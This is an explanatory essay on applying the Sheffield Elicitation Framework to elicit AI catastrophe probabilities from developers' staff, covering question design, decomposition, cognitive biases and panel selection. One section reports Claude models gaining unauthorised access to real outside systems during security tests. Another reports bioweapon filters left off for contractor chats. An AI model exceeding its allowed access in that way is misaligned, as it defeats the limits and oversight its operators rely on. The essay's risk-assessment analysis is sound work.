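# Eliciting AI Risk Probabilities from Developers' Staff: The SHELF Protocol and Its Limits

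## Expert elicitation and why AI developers' staff would be asked

Expert elicitation means questioning experts to express their knowledge of something uncertain as probabilities. Government agencies, drug companies and safety regulators use it when they have to make decisions with little or no hard data. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is one of several established protocols for doing this. In a SHELF session, a small group of experts judge an unknown number privately, then discuss their judgements with the help of a facilitator and agree on a single probability distribution for it.

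AI has not caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of one. The few companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, hold much of the evidence on how likely it is. Their staff in safety, research, product and management see some of that evidence, but they also have strong stakes in what it implies, through their pay, careers and often their convictions. The question is whether SHELF's steps could elicit usable probabilities of catastrophe from people in that position.

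### Probability as a degree of belief

In expert elicitation, a probability measures how strongly a particular person believes something, given what that person knows. Someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3, for example, would regard 30 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Elicitation uses this definition because frequencies, such as the share of coin tosses that come up heads, are little help with an event that will happen once or not at all. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) traces this view of probability back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, with later contributions from Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. Two people can hold different probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake, because they may know different things, so the choice of whom to ask matters a good deal.

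When the unknown is a number, we need a probability distribution rather than a single probability, to show how a person's belief is spread over all the values the number might have. On one of his training courses, O'Hagan used the example of a taxi driver who must take a customer 22 miles to Heathrow Airport by 17:45 on a Friday. Google Maps estimates 33 minutes in usual traffic. Friday's journey time has one true value, which nobody yet knows. If the driver thinks the time is equally likely to be above or below 45 minutes, then 45 is the driver's median. If the driver also thinks the time is equally likely to fall below 38 minutes, between 38 and 45, between 45 and 53, or above 53, then 38 and 53 are the lower and upper quartiles.

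Three numbers are enough to draw a smooth curve, which gives probabilities for journey times that the driver never considered. A lognormal curve, a common shape that stretches further on the high side, gives roughly a 12% chance that the journey takes over an hour and a 4% chance that it takes over 70 minutes. A driver willing to accept that 4% risk would collect the customer at 16:35.

O'Hagan's experiment with the taxi journey also suggests why experts using SHELF judge the middle of the distribution, while the extremes are read from a fitted curve. He first asked some participants for a time they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed, and others for a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. The sample was small, but people apparently interpret both requests as "very likely" and give the same number. This is a problem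 for anyone studying catastrophe, which lies in the tail, the extreme part of a distribution. The 4% in the taxi example came from the shape of the curve, not from anything the driver knew about 70-minute journeys.

### From the Delphi method to SHELF

Structured questioning of experts goes back to the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. Experts answer in several rounds, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers after each, and have limited contact with one another. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of human experts, traces the core principles of structured elicitation to this design. Nuclear safety was another early application because serious reactor accidents are too rare to assess from statistics alone, which is also a problem for assessing AI risk. For its 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants,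 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put formal questions to panels of experts.

Over the same decades, psychologists were finding faults in the judgements that such methods collect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1974 that people answer hard questions with mental short cuts that work well in daily life but cause systematic errors elsewhere. Elicitation protocols are largely designed to guard against those errors. Between 2003 and 2006, Britain's National Health Service funded a project in which statisticians and psychologists worked out the best practice of the time. The resulting book, *Uncertain Judgements* (2006), shaped the early thinking behind SHELF. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, University of Sheffield statisticians who co-wrote the book, went on to develop the framework, mainly because of discussions in a project on microbial risk, according to the SHELF website.

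In 2014 the European Food Safety Authority recommended a version of SHELF, a form of Delphi, and Roger Cooke's method, which weights experts by their answers to seed questions that the organisers already know the answers to. O'Hagan concedes that nobody knows which of the three is the most accurate. A fair trial would need to assign many real experts at random to different protocols and ask them questions in their own field whose answers later become known.

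The SHELF package of documents and templates is now in its fourth version, which added, among other things, a way to judge one quantity conditionally on another. Its software, Oakley's *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (2026), fits curves to a few probability judgements and displays what they imply. It reached version 1.13.0 in April 2026. The method's most visible use is in health research. *Expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for estimating how long patients survive. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline has used it in 50 clinical trials to judge beforehand how likely a trial is to succeed, according to the University of Sheffield's *Approaching uncertainty*. This use is the closest to the AI case because a company is applying the method to its own products. But a trial's result shows which experts were too optimistic,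 and the company itself bears the loss from a bad estimate.

### The steps of a SHELF session

1. The organisers recruit about four to eight experts and compile an evidence dossier, a single document that puts the relevant evidence before all of them. The experts read a draft and add what they think is missing.
2. The facilitator, who runs the session without acting as an expert, trains the experts in judging probabilities and takes them through a practice question.
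3. The group agrees on an exact definition of the quantity of interest, the number they are to judge.
4. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, outside which the true value would be very surprising, and then usually a median and quartiles.
5. The facilitator reveals everyone's judgements, and the experts explain and debate their differences.
6. The experts agree on what a rational impartial observer (RIO), an imagined listener to the whole discussion, might reasonably believe.
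7. The facilitator fits a distribution to that shared judgement and points out its consequences, and the experts accept it or revise.

Written templates record every step, including any conflicts of interest, but not who said what. The work is slow. At a one-day workshop O'Hagan ran in 2014 on illness in the British population in 2035, five experts spent the morning on training and evidence and produced only three distributions that day. The procedure also can't create knowledge that the group lacks. Oakley told the University of Sheffield, "If the experts really don't know then that's what SHELF will show."

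### What developers' staff know

Staff know about models that the public has never used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal system called Model 2. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company had no plan to release it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the report, Anthropic rated Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the other model the report covers. Outsiders who judged the frontier in July 2026 by the models on sale were therefore judging weaker systems than the ones employees had access to.

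Staff also know how fast the work is going. In the public version of its August document, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. A best guess with a note on which way it is more likely to be wrong is already a rough probability distribution, whereas readers of the public version learned only that the figure was below two.

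Staff also have inside knowledge of incidents, though it is patchy. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator. During those roughly seven months, an employee asked how often such incidents happened could have sincerely given too low an answer.

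Safeguards also do not always operate as designed. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, up to April 2026, those filters were not running on contractors' conversations with the models, which numbered about 133 million, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An outsider relying on the company's published safety measures would have had little reason to suspect this. Some safeguards also depend on what managers would do under pressure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a promise to take a system offline within a day of discovering that it is unsafe. The promise's value depends on whether executives would really keep it, and the paper proposes using the Delphi method to put probabilities on such claims. Employees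 who have seen earlier decisions up close have better evidence of how executives would act than almost anyone else.

Outside evaluators can close part of the gap. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, obtained internal models and private information from four developers. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, and even then some of its evidence came from asking employees. It interviewed about 15 of them and read internal staff surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic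 in October 2026* (2026).

A probability from staff could likewise convey a judgement without revealing the trade secrets behind it, but nobody outside the company could then check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even with access to it, both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it.

### What developers' staff do not know

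A catastrophe depends on more than a model's abilities. In a biological attack, somebody must want to carry it out, obtain materials, avoid the police and make the weapon work. The death toll then depends on hospitals, vaccines, governments and how the public behaves. Employees of an AI company learn little about any of this from their work. They do see some attackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) contains case studies of people who misused Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, but these are only people who chose Anthropic's product and whom Anthropic noticed. Staff at one developer also lack inside knowledge of other developers' models, and a catastrophe could begin with one of those.

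An employee's single figure for "AI catastrophe" combines informed judgement about models and safeguards with something closer to an educated layperson's guess about epidemics, policing and politics, and it is hard to tell from the figure how much comes from each. Staff are better placed to judge the steps towards a catastrophe that they can observe, while specialists in public health, security or government are better placed to judge the rest.

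### What developers have published

A short search found no developer that has published a full structured elicitation of its staff on catastrophic risk, though companies may have run such exercises privately. Individual employees have given figures. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's August assessment raised its rating for misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Because the assessment grades risk in words, readers cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

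Structured methods have been applied to narrower parts of the subject. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a two-round method related to Delphi, in which experts estimate alone, discuss, and estimate again without having to agree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same procedure to AI-assisted cyberattacks. A single ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and written reasons.

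The closest thing to a staff elicitation is a survey that Anthropic ran for its February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the company's tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. From this conclusion about capability, Anthropic itself inferred that the risk from automated research was very low.

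METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the evidence in the original report alone, but later evidence also indicated that the model could not do research in key areas. METR recommended different framing, a larger sample and finer response options. A protocol such as SHELF settles the wording of the question and the form of the answers before anyone gives a judgement, but its usual group of four to eight people is smaller than the sample METR thought too small.

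## What is being estimated: an event, a quantity or a frequency

Organisers could ask an employee about AI catastrophe in at least three ways: whether a particular catastrophe will happen by a certain date, how many people AI will kill by that date, or how often such catastrophes would happen if conditions stayed the same. Each question needs a different kind of answer, and SHELF's steps do not suit them all equally well.

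### Events, quantities and frequencies

An event either happens or does not, so a single probability expresses what a person believes about it. An employee who puts the probability of a catastrophe before 2032 at 2% has no median or quartiles to add.

A quantity, such as deaths or financial losses, needs a distribution, which SHELF is designed to produce. O'Hagan noted in *Welcome to SHELF v4* that the fourth version added a template for discrete quantities, which take separate values such as 0, 1 and 2. Formally, an event is the simplest discrete quantity, equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. But SHELF's usual questions reveal very little about an event's probability, because the median and both quartiles are zero if an employee gives the event any probability below 25%.

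The same thing happens with deaths. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI-assisted biological attack will kill anyone in the next five years. The median and quartiles for the number of deaths are all zero, so the facilitator learns nothing about how many people an attack might kill. It works better to ask first for the probability of an attack, and then for a distribution of deaths if an attack occurs. The SHELF software can combine the two answers into one distribution.

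Sometimes a single threshold captures most of a risk. Rougier (2019), in *Confidence in risk assessments*, gives two conditions for this, using volcanoes as his main example. Losses from events below the threshold must be negligible, and two events above it in the same year must be very unlikely. The expected yearly loss is then roughly the probability of at least one large event multiplied by the average loss if one occurs. This approximation is reasonable for AI-assisted pandemics but poor for harms that build up from many small incidents, such as fraud.

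A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens, such as the share of patients who are alive after ten years or the share of attempts that get past a model's filters. It has one true value, even if nobody knows it, so it is a quantity and an expert can give a median and quartiles for it. Oakley and colleagues used SHELF this way for survival. But a frequency is easy to confuse with a probability, because both lie between 0 and 1.

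### What a distribution over the probability of catastrophe could mean

As *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* explains, SHELF is used to elicit judgements about things that have one true value, and a degree of belief has none. People often make statements such as "my probability of catastrophe is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%", which treat the probability itself as an unknown quantity, so SHELF can't be applied to them as they stand. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, points out that once we see whether an event has happened, its probability becomes one or zero. Observing a single event therefore couldn't show that 3% was right and 5% wrong.

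One possible meaning is uncertainty about a frequency. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gives the example of a die that may be loaded. (The paper dates from the 1980s and went online in 2013.) Each possible loading implies a long-run frequency of twos, and a person can believe in some loadings more than others. This makes sense because someone could throw the die thousands of times. Catastrophes have no such run of similar trials, since the models, safeguards and laws of 2031 will differ from those of 2027. The frequency reading therefore suits parts of the problem that repeat, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request, better than the catastrophe as a whole.

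A range could also describe how far a person's belief might move with more evidence. Pearl, building on an idea of de Finetti's, compares an ordinary coin with one made in a crooked gambler's basement. He supposes an 80% chance that the gambler's coin is fair, and a 10% chance each that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. Both coins have a 50% probability of heads on the next toss, but we are less sure about the gambler's coin because we can name plausible facts that would change that probability.

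Two employees could both give a 2% probability of catastrophe. One would say 2% whatever next year's safety tests showed. The other sees a 20% chance that current training produces models that deceive their makers, and would put the probability of catastrophe at 10% if it does and almost zero if it does not. For a regulator who had to act today, the two estimates would justify the same precautions, but a regulator who could wait for better tests would want to know which employee had given the figure.

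Rougier applies this idea by asking the expert for a 90% interval for the probability they would assign if the assessment were repeated in five years. He illustrates the need for this question with the film *Zero Dark Thirty*, in which a CIA officer gives "a soft sixty" per cent chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain house. "Soft" could mean that the officer expects to change his mind, or that 60% is the most he would say. If the director had asked how far the figure might move in the next two weeks, he would have known whether waiting was worthwhile.

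The organisers can check Rougier's interval later. But Rougier acknowledges that it also gives experts a reason to cheat, because someone whose opinion has moved outside the interval may prefer to report a figure inside it. A further difficulty for AI is that if employees answer a question about "the coming year" every year, their figures will change partly because the models have changed. Keeping the event and closing date the same avoids this.

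An interval of this kind can also be narrow just because the expert expects to learn nothing new. Pearl discusses a doctor who gives a patient a 10% chance of stomach cancer. If the patient refuses to answer questions, the doctor's figure will not change, but the doctor has no reason to be surer of it. Similarly, an employee who expects no progress in detecting deceptive models could expect to give the same figure next year and still be very unsure of it.

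Finally, a range could show the spread between experts' estimates, which measures their disagreement rather than their uncertainty. Five employees who have read the same internal report might all say 1%, even though each would readily change that figure. Employees of one company share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weak grounds for confidence.

For a single catastrophe, the organisers should ask for one probability and ask separately what would change it and by how much. They should ask for quartiles only when they can say what the unknown quantity is.

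### Why the mean is the probability for the coming year

Suppose an expert believes that some kind of catastrophe has a fixed yearly chance, but can only place that chance between 0.01% and 10%. If the expert's belief is log-uniform, each tenfold range is equally likely: 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and 1% to 10%.

The median is the midpoint on this scale, √(0.0001 × 0.1) = 0.0032, or about 0.3%. The mean is much higher:

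(0.1 − 0.0001) / ln(0.1 / 0.0001) = 0.0999 / 6.908 = 0.0145, or about 1.4%.

The expert's probability of a catastrophe in the coming year is the mean of the yearly chances they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. For example, if the yearly chance were equally likely to be 0.03%, 0.3% or 3%, then 10,000 years at each chance would contain about 3, 30 and 300 catastrophes. That is 333 catastrophes in 30,000 years, or 1.1% of the years, which is the mean of the three chances. An insurer who set premiums by the middle value of 0.3% would expect only 90 catastrophes and charge too little.

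In general, we find the probability of an event by multiplying each possible chance of it by how strongly we believe in that chance, then adding up the results. Kyburg shows that a clever bettor could exploit a person whose probability differed from this sum. He and Pearl both conclude that probabilities of probabilities need no special mathematics. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) restates in modern terms that these probabilities follow entirely from the ordinary model a person already has.

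The distribution still matters over longer periods. Ten independent years at the mean chance would give a 13.6% probability of at least one catastrophe, but the expert's full distribution gives 11.7%, because each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the yearly chance is low. After ten such years, the expert's probability for the eleventh would have fallen to 1.0%. These figures hold only if the yearly chance is fixed, which is hard to defend for AI while models keep getting more capable.

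About nine-tenths of the 1.4% mean comes from the possibility that the chance lies between 1% and 10%. If the expert raised the top of the range from 10% to 30%, the mean would rise to 3.7%. Lowering the bottom from 0.01% to 0.001% would only reduce it to 1.1%. The figure a decision-maker needs therefore depends mostly on the top of the range, and the taxi experiment suggested that people judge extremes badly.

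### Writing a question that has an answer

Unless experts share an exact definition of what they are estimating, their estimates may differ only because they read the question differently. Developers' own documents offer limited help with the wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no numerical probabilities attached to any specific risk in OpenAI's framework. That framework defined its critical thresholds by "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector", and two careful employees could agree about a model but disagree about whether it had crossed such a threshold.

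The question "What is the probability that AI leads to doom?" needs a threshold of harm, because doom might mean human extinction, the end of democracy or a very bad recession. More than one million deaths is a workable threshold. It is best to use only one kind of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and an expert thinking of the losses would naturally give a higher probability than one thinking of the deaths.

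The question also needs a time period. "Before the end of 2031" is better than "eventually", but it leaves open whether an attack in December 2031 counts if most of its victims die in 2032. The organisers should say when the attack must begin and how long afterwards they will count deaths.

AI's causal role is harder to define, because by 2031 attackers of every kind will probably use AI for something, even if only to translate a document. The question should require that the model gave help the attackers could not have found elsewhere, and the organisers should name a panel to decide disputed cases.

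Finally, the question has to state what it assumes about safeguards and policy. An employee who assumes that safeguards work as the company describes them will leave out failures like the lapse in Anthropic's biological weapon filters. An employee who expects governments to impose strict new laws will give a lower figure than a colleague who expects none, even if they agree about everything else. After these changes the question might read:

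> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will anyone begin a biological attack that kills more than one million people within a year of the first infection, and in which a general-purpose AI model gave the attackers technical help they could not have found elsewhere? Assume that the laws in force on 1 January 2027 do not change, and that developers' safeguards work as well as you expect them to.

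A good test of a question is whether someone who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what was meant. This version roughly passes, thanks to the panel. It assumes that the laws won't change, so if they do, nobody will be able to score the answers. Without that assumption, though, engineers would have to forecast politics. The question also covers only one kind of catastrophe, so the organisers would need separate questions for others, such as cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

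### Breaking a question into parts

Even a well-written question can be too hard to answer directly. *Probabilistic uncertainty specification* (O'Hagan, 2012) introduced a general technique called elaboration, which replaces a difficult quantity with several that are easier to judge and that together determine it. The 2014 workshop on illness in Britain used this technique because the government wanted to know how many long-term conditions people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. According to *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the organisers wrote this number as the 2012 rate of such conditions, adjusted by the percentage change in the rate by 2035 and multiplied by the number of people aged 85 and over in 2035. Good data existed for the 2012 rate and the future population, so the experts only had to judge the change.

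The question about a biological attack breaks down into a chain of events. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

1. A model that could give decisive help with a biological weapon becomes available to the public or leaks (0.5).
2. If so, a group that wants to cause mass death tries to use it (0.2).
3. If so, the group gets past the safeguards and the police and releases a working weapon (0.1).
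4. If so, more than one million people die (0.3).

Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%. The chain lets the organisers put each step to the people who know most about it, so developers' staff would judge the first step and the part of the third that concerns safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which discusses models built from Delphi panels and simulations, recommends that panels on biological risk include weapons experts and biodefence practitioners as well as biosecurity specialists.

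The drawback is that errors multiply too. If every estimate in the chain is half what it should be, the true answer is 1 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 4.8%. If every estimate is twice what it should be, the true answer is about 0.02%. A twofold error is small for questions like these, but the two results differ by a factor of 256.

Four unrelated errors are unlikely to line up like that. If each estimate were equally likely to be twice or half the true value, the errors would cancel exactly in 6 cases out of 16, and all four would be in the same direction in only 2. But the errors of people at one company may well be related. Someone who thinks too highly of the company's safeguards may also expect a dangerous model to leak later than it will, and colleagues who talk every day can share a mistake. Using different experts for different steps makes related errors less likely.

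The organisers can also influence the answer by their choice of steps. People rarely give a step a probability of exactly one, so a longer chain tends to produce a lower final probability. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%. A step is worth adding only if someone has knowledge about it that the estimate would otherwise leave out.

### When the parts depend on one another

In the 2014 workshop, the experts could treat the three parts as independent. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* defines two quantities as independent for an expert if learning about one would not change the expert's beliefs about the other. O'Hagan's example is the date of the next British general election and the date of the next total lunar eclipse visible from his home.

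The steps towards an attack, by contrast, depend on one another. A group skilled enough to make a working weapon is probably also good at spreading it, so the chance of a million deaths is higher after a successful release than for an average plot. Each step in the chain therefore begins with "if so". An expert who judged the steps separately and then multiplied the probabilities would get too low an answer.

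Dependence between safeguards can be especially misleading. Suppose a model has two filters, each of which misses one dangerous request in ten. If they fail independently, one request in a hundred gets past both. If half of each filter's failures come from a shared cause, such as a disguise that works on both, more than five in a hundred get through. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes one at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

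Dependence can also link different places where a disaster might start. *Assessing Risks Through the Determination of Rare Event Probabilities*, a 1982 study of gas tanker spills and reactor meltdowns caused by earthquakes, treated this as a central difficulty in judging rare catastrophes. AI developers that use similar training methods might be linked in the same way, since their models could well share flaws.

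For this reason, some authors list factors without multiplying them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the weakness of safeguards as a separate factor alongside a system's abilities and permissions. It does not present the combined expression as a probability of catastrophe, because it specifies neither the factors' weights nor how they interact.

Shared uncertainty about the future has a similar effect. Suppose two steps each have a probability of 5% if models improve slowly and 35% if they improve quickly, and an expert thinks slow and fast progress equally likely. Each step averages 20%, and multiplying the averages gives a 4% chance that both happen. Multiplying within each future first gives 0.25% for slow progress and 12.25% for fast progress, which average 6.25%.

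SHELF's way of judging one quantity conditionally on another, called the extension method, handles this kind of case. Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, used it at the drug company Novartis for fevipiprant, an asthma drug. Early trials had measured the drug's effect on certain cells in patients' sputum, but nobody had data on what mattered most in the final trials, which was how often patients had serious asthma attacks. The method has four steps:

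1. The analysts obtain a distribution for the effect on the cells, in this case from trial data.
2. The experts give a full distribution for the effect on attacks, assuming that the effect on the cells equals its median.
3. They then give only a median for the effect on attacks, assuming several higher and lower values for the cells.
4. Software fills in the rest, and simulation produces an overall distribution for the effect on attacks.

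Holzhauer and colleagues report that the results of the final trials were well in line with the judgements the experts had made before those trials ended. For AI, the known quantity might be how capable the best models are in 2029, and experts would judge the probability of an attack at several levels of capability. Employees could give the distribution for capability and leave much of the rest to others.

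When neither quantity comes before the other, SHELF has a simpler alternative. The experts judge each quantity separately and then give the probability that both will turn out on the same side of their medians. A probability of 50% means no link, and higher values mean the two tend to rise together. Holzhauer and colleagues recommend this method for only two or three quantities.

### How the list of categories changes the answers

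Any breakdown of catastrophe into separate routes will leave some out, and people are bad at allowing for what a list omits. *Facts vs. Fears* recounts a 1978 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. One group of students saw six main causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems", and estimated what share of failures each one caused. Another group saw the same diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief.

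The students with the full diagram gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and 39% to the three causes the second group did not see. The second group should therefore have given about 46.8% to "all other problems", but gave 14%. They moved most of the missing share to the causes still listed; for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

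Expertise helped very little. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Those given the shortened diagram assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", while the answers of those given the full diagram implied 44.1%. The mechanics surely knew that cars have ignition systems but failed to think of them when giving their estimates, and AI developers' staff could make the same mistake about risks they know well.

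Splitting a category has a similar effect even when nothing is missing. In a small experiment O'Hagan ran on a training course, people estimated how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. They gave an average probability of 7.7% to "less than 60" when it was one category, but 10.4% in total when he split it into two. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* suggests that this happens because people start by giving every category on the list the same probability and then adjust too little.

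The effect is real, but its size varies. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four earlier studies with 603 Americans. In one type of question, some participants judged whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, while others judged whether the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Such differences in wording changed people's probabilities in most tests, though less than in the original studies. They had no consistent effect in one scenario, or when people chose between bets instead of stating a probability.

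An employee who judges "misuse", "loss of control" and "other" will therefore probably give a lower total for AI catastrophe than one who judges ten named routes. Either list will influence the answer. Organisers could ask for the total before showing any list, then ask for the parts and have the employee reconcile the two. They could also give different lists to different employees, which would at least show how much the list affects the answer.

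## Preparing experts and recording their individual judgements

The first half of a SHELF session ends when the experts see one another's figures. Most of its steps guard against four errors in judging probabilities: anchoring, availability, the range-frequency compromise and overconfidence. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan reports experiments on three of these errors. His participants were a convenience sample of people attending his training courses, but he randomly assigned them different versions of each question.

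### Four errors of judgement

Anchoring means keeping an estimate too close to the number it started from. O'Hagan told participants that 52.0 million people in England and Wales had stated their religion in the 2011 census, of whom 33.2 million were Christian. The other 18.8 million were Buddhist, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim, Sikh, of another religion or of none. He asked for the probability that more than 8 million of them were Muslim, and the probability that more than 2 million were. Some participants got the 8 million question first and others got the 2 million question first, and nobody could go back and change their first answer.

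About 90 people answered each version, on ten courses over four years. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average for both questions, and this held on every course, with one reversal. Some participants may have taken the number as a hint about the answer, but experts in a real session could do that too.

Availability means judging an event more likely because examples of it come easily to mind. People tend to underestimate the danger of driving because most car crashes, unlike plane crashes, don't make the news. Experts likewise give too much weight to recent evidence and to evidence they helped produce. An employee who has just spent a month investigating one incident will probably think of it when asked about incidents in general.

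The range-frequency compromise is a tendency to spread probability too evenly over the categories offered. O'Hagan tested this with a question about China's Olympic medals. Participants who saw eight categories, one of them "less than 60", gave that category 7.7% on average. Those who saw it split at 50, making nine categories in all, gave the two parts a combined average of 10.4%. Both groups were shown China's totals from all previous Summer Games.

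People who spread their probability evenly across the categories would have given totals below 60 a probability of 12.5% with eight categories and 22.2% with nine. Participants evidently relied mostly on what they knew about medals, but the extra category seems to have raised their answers. O'Hagan says the result supports the principle but does not prove it.

Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow. In some studies, as few as 65% of the intervals that people were 95% sure about contained the right answer. O'Hagan suggests several reasons besides people having too much faith in their own knowledge. Researchers may choose quiz questions with surprising answers, which would catch out even sensible people. Experts may narrow their ranges to look knowledgeable, or widen them if they fear the consequences of being wrong. People may also be unable to tell 95% from other high levels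 of confidence.

The taxi experiment bears on this last explanation. Participants first gave either a "95%" bound or an "almost sure" bound, and both averaged about 90 minutes. Each participant then had to give the other bound. Those who had started with 95% gave a higher number for "almost sure", and those who had started with "almost sure" gave a lower number for 95%. They understood that the two bounds should differ, but only once they had a number to compare with. Someone's stated 95% bound therefore depends partly on what they were asked just before.

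The class was small, but the result supports SHELF's practice of asking experts for a plausible range without attaching a probability to it, and relying on their quartiles instead. In Cooke's method, experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and O'Hagan thinks it unwise to rely on the 5th or 95th.

Older laboratory work also suggests that people judge the middle of a distribution better than its extremes. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, describes an experiment in which people briefly saw grids of 400 red and blue squares and estimated the share that were red. In this and similar experiments, the average estimate was usually within 5% of the truth. People can also estimate the median of a list of numbers reasonably well, even when the list is lopsided, but their estimates of its mean fall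 too close to the median. They struggle with extremes, largely because they can't easily think of comparable events.

This is a problem for AI risk, where decision-makers often need the mean of a very skewed distribution. SHELF avoids this by asking experts for the median and quartiles, then calculating the mean from the curve fitted to their answers. Dstl notes that the people in these experiments could see the data, which experts in an elicitation cannot.

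### Choosing the experts

O'Hagan says that four to eight experts are usually enough to cover the range of opinion in a field, and that more tend to lengthen the discussion without adding much. Dstl repeats the reasons from an internet article about meetings: one person in a group of three can control the others by holding the deciding vote, groups of four often split into two pairs, and some people in groups of more than eight get too little attention. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found agreement on a slightly larger group of five to ten.

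The five experts at the 2014 workshop on illness in Britain were a statistician, a director of public health, a health service officer, a policy analyst and an epidemiologist. A panel on how well a developer's biological weapon filters work could similarly include an engineer who builds the filters, a researcher who tries to get past them, an investigator of misuse, a biosecurity specialist and a statistician. At least one should come from outside the company. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes how GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) used SHELF for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. GSK tries to include some experts who are independent of the drug project, because the project's own members may be too optimistic, and usually includes a statistician who knows the project well.

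Bojke and colleagues warn that asking experts to recommend other experts may produce a panel of similar people. This could easily happen at an AI developer, where a safety researcher would probably name other safety researchers. It would be better to list the kinds of knowledge the question needs and then look for someone with each.

The experts must also be willing to listen. People with very fixed opinions, however senior, make it hard for a group to agree, so O'Hagan suggests asking them to submit their judgements in writing for the panel to consider. An AI company's founder who has spent years telling the public how dangerous or how safe AI is would be an obvious candidate for a written submission.

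O'Hagan also advises against inviting anyone who will defer to another member of the panel, so a manager and a direct report should not sit on the same panel. Writing the first judgements privately gives the junior person only limited protection, because the facilitator soon reveals everyone's figures and asks for the reasons for them. In a group of six, the manager will quickly work out whose figure is whose. An employee who expects this, and whose next promotion depends on the manager, may write down a safe figure from the start.

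The organisers can avoid the problem by choosing people from different teams, or by having the manager contribute in writing. If the manager writes, they should hold back the manager's figure until the others have recorded their own, so that it doesn't anchor their judgements. At a small company where everyone answers to the same two or three executives, a method that keeps the experts anonymous to one another, such as Delphi, may be safer than SHELF.

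### The evidence dossier

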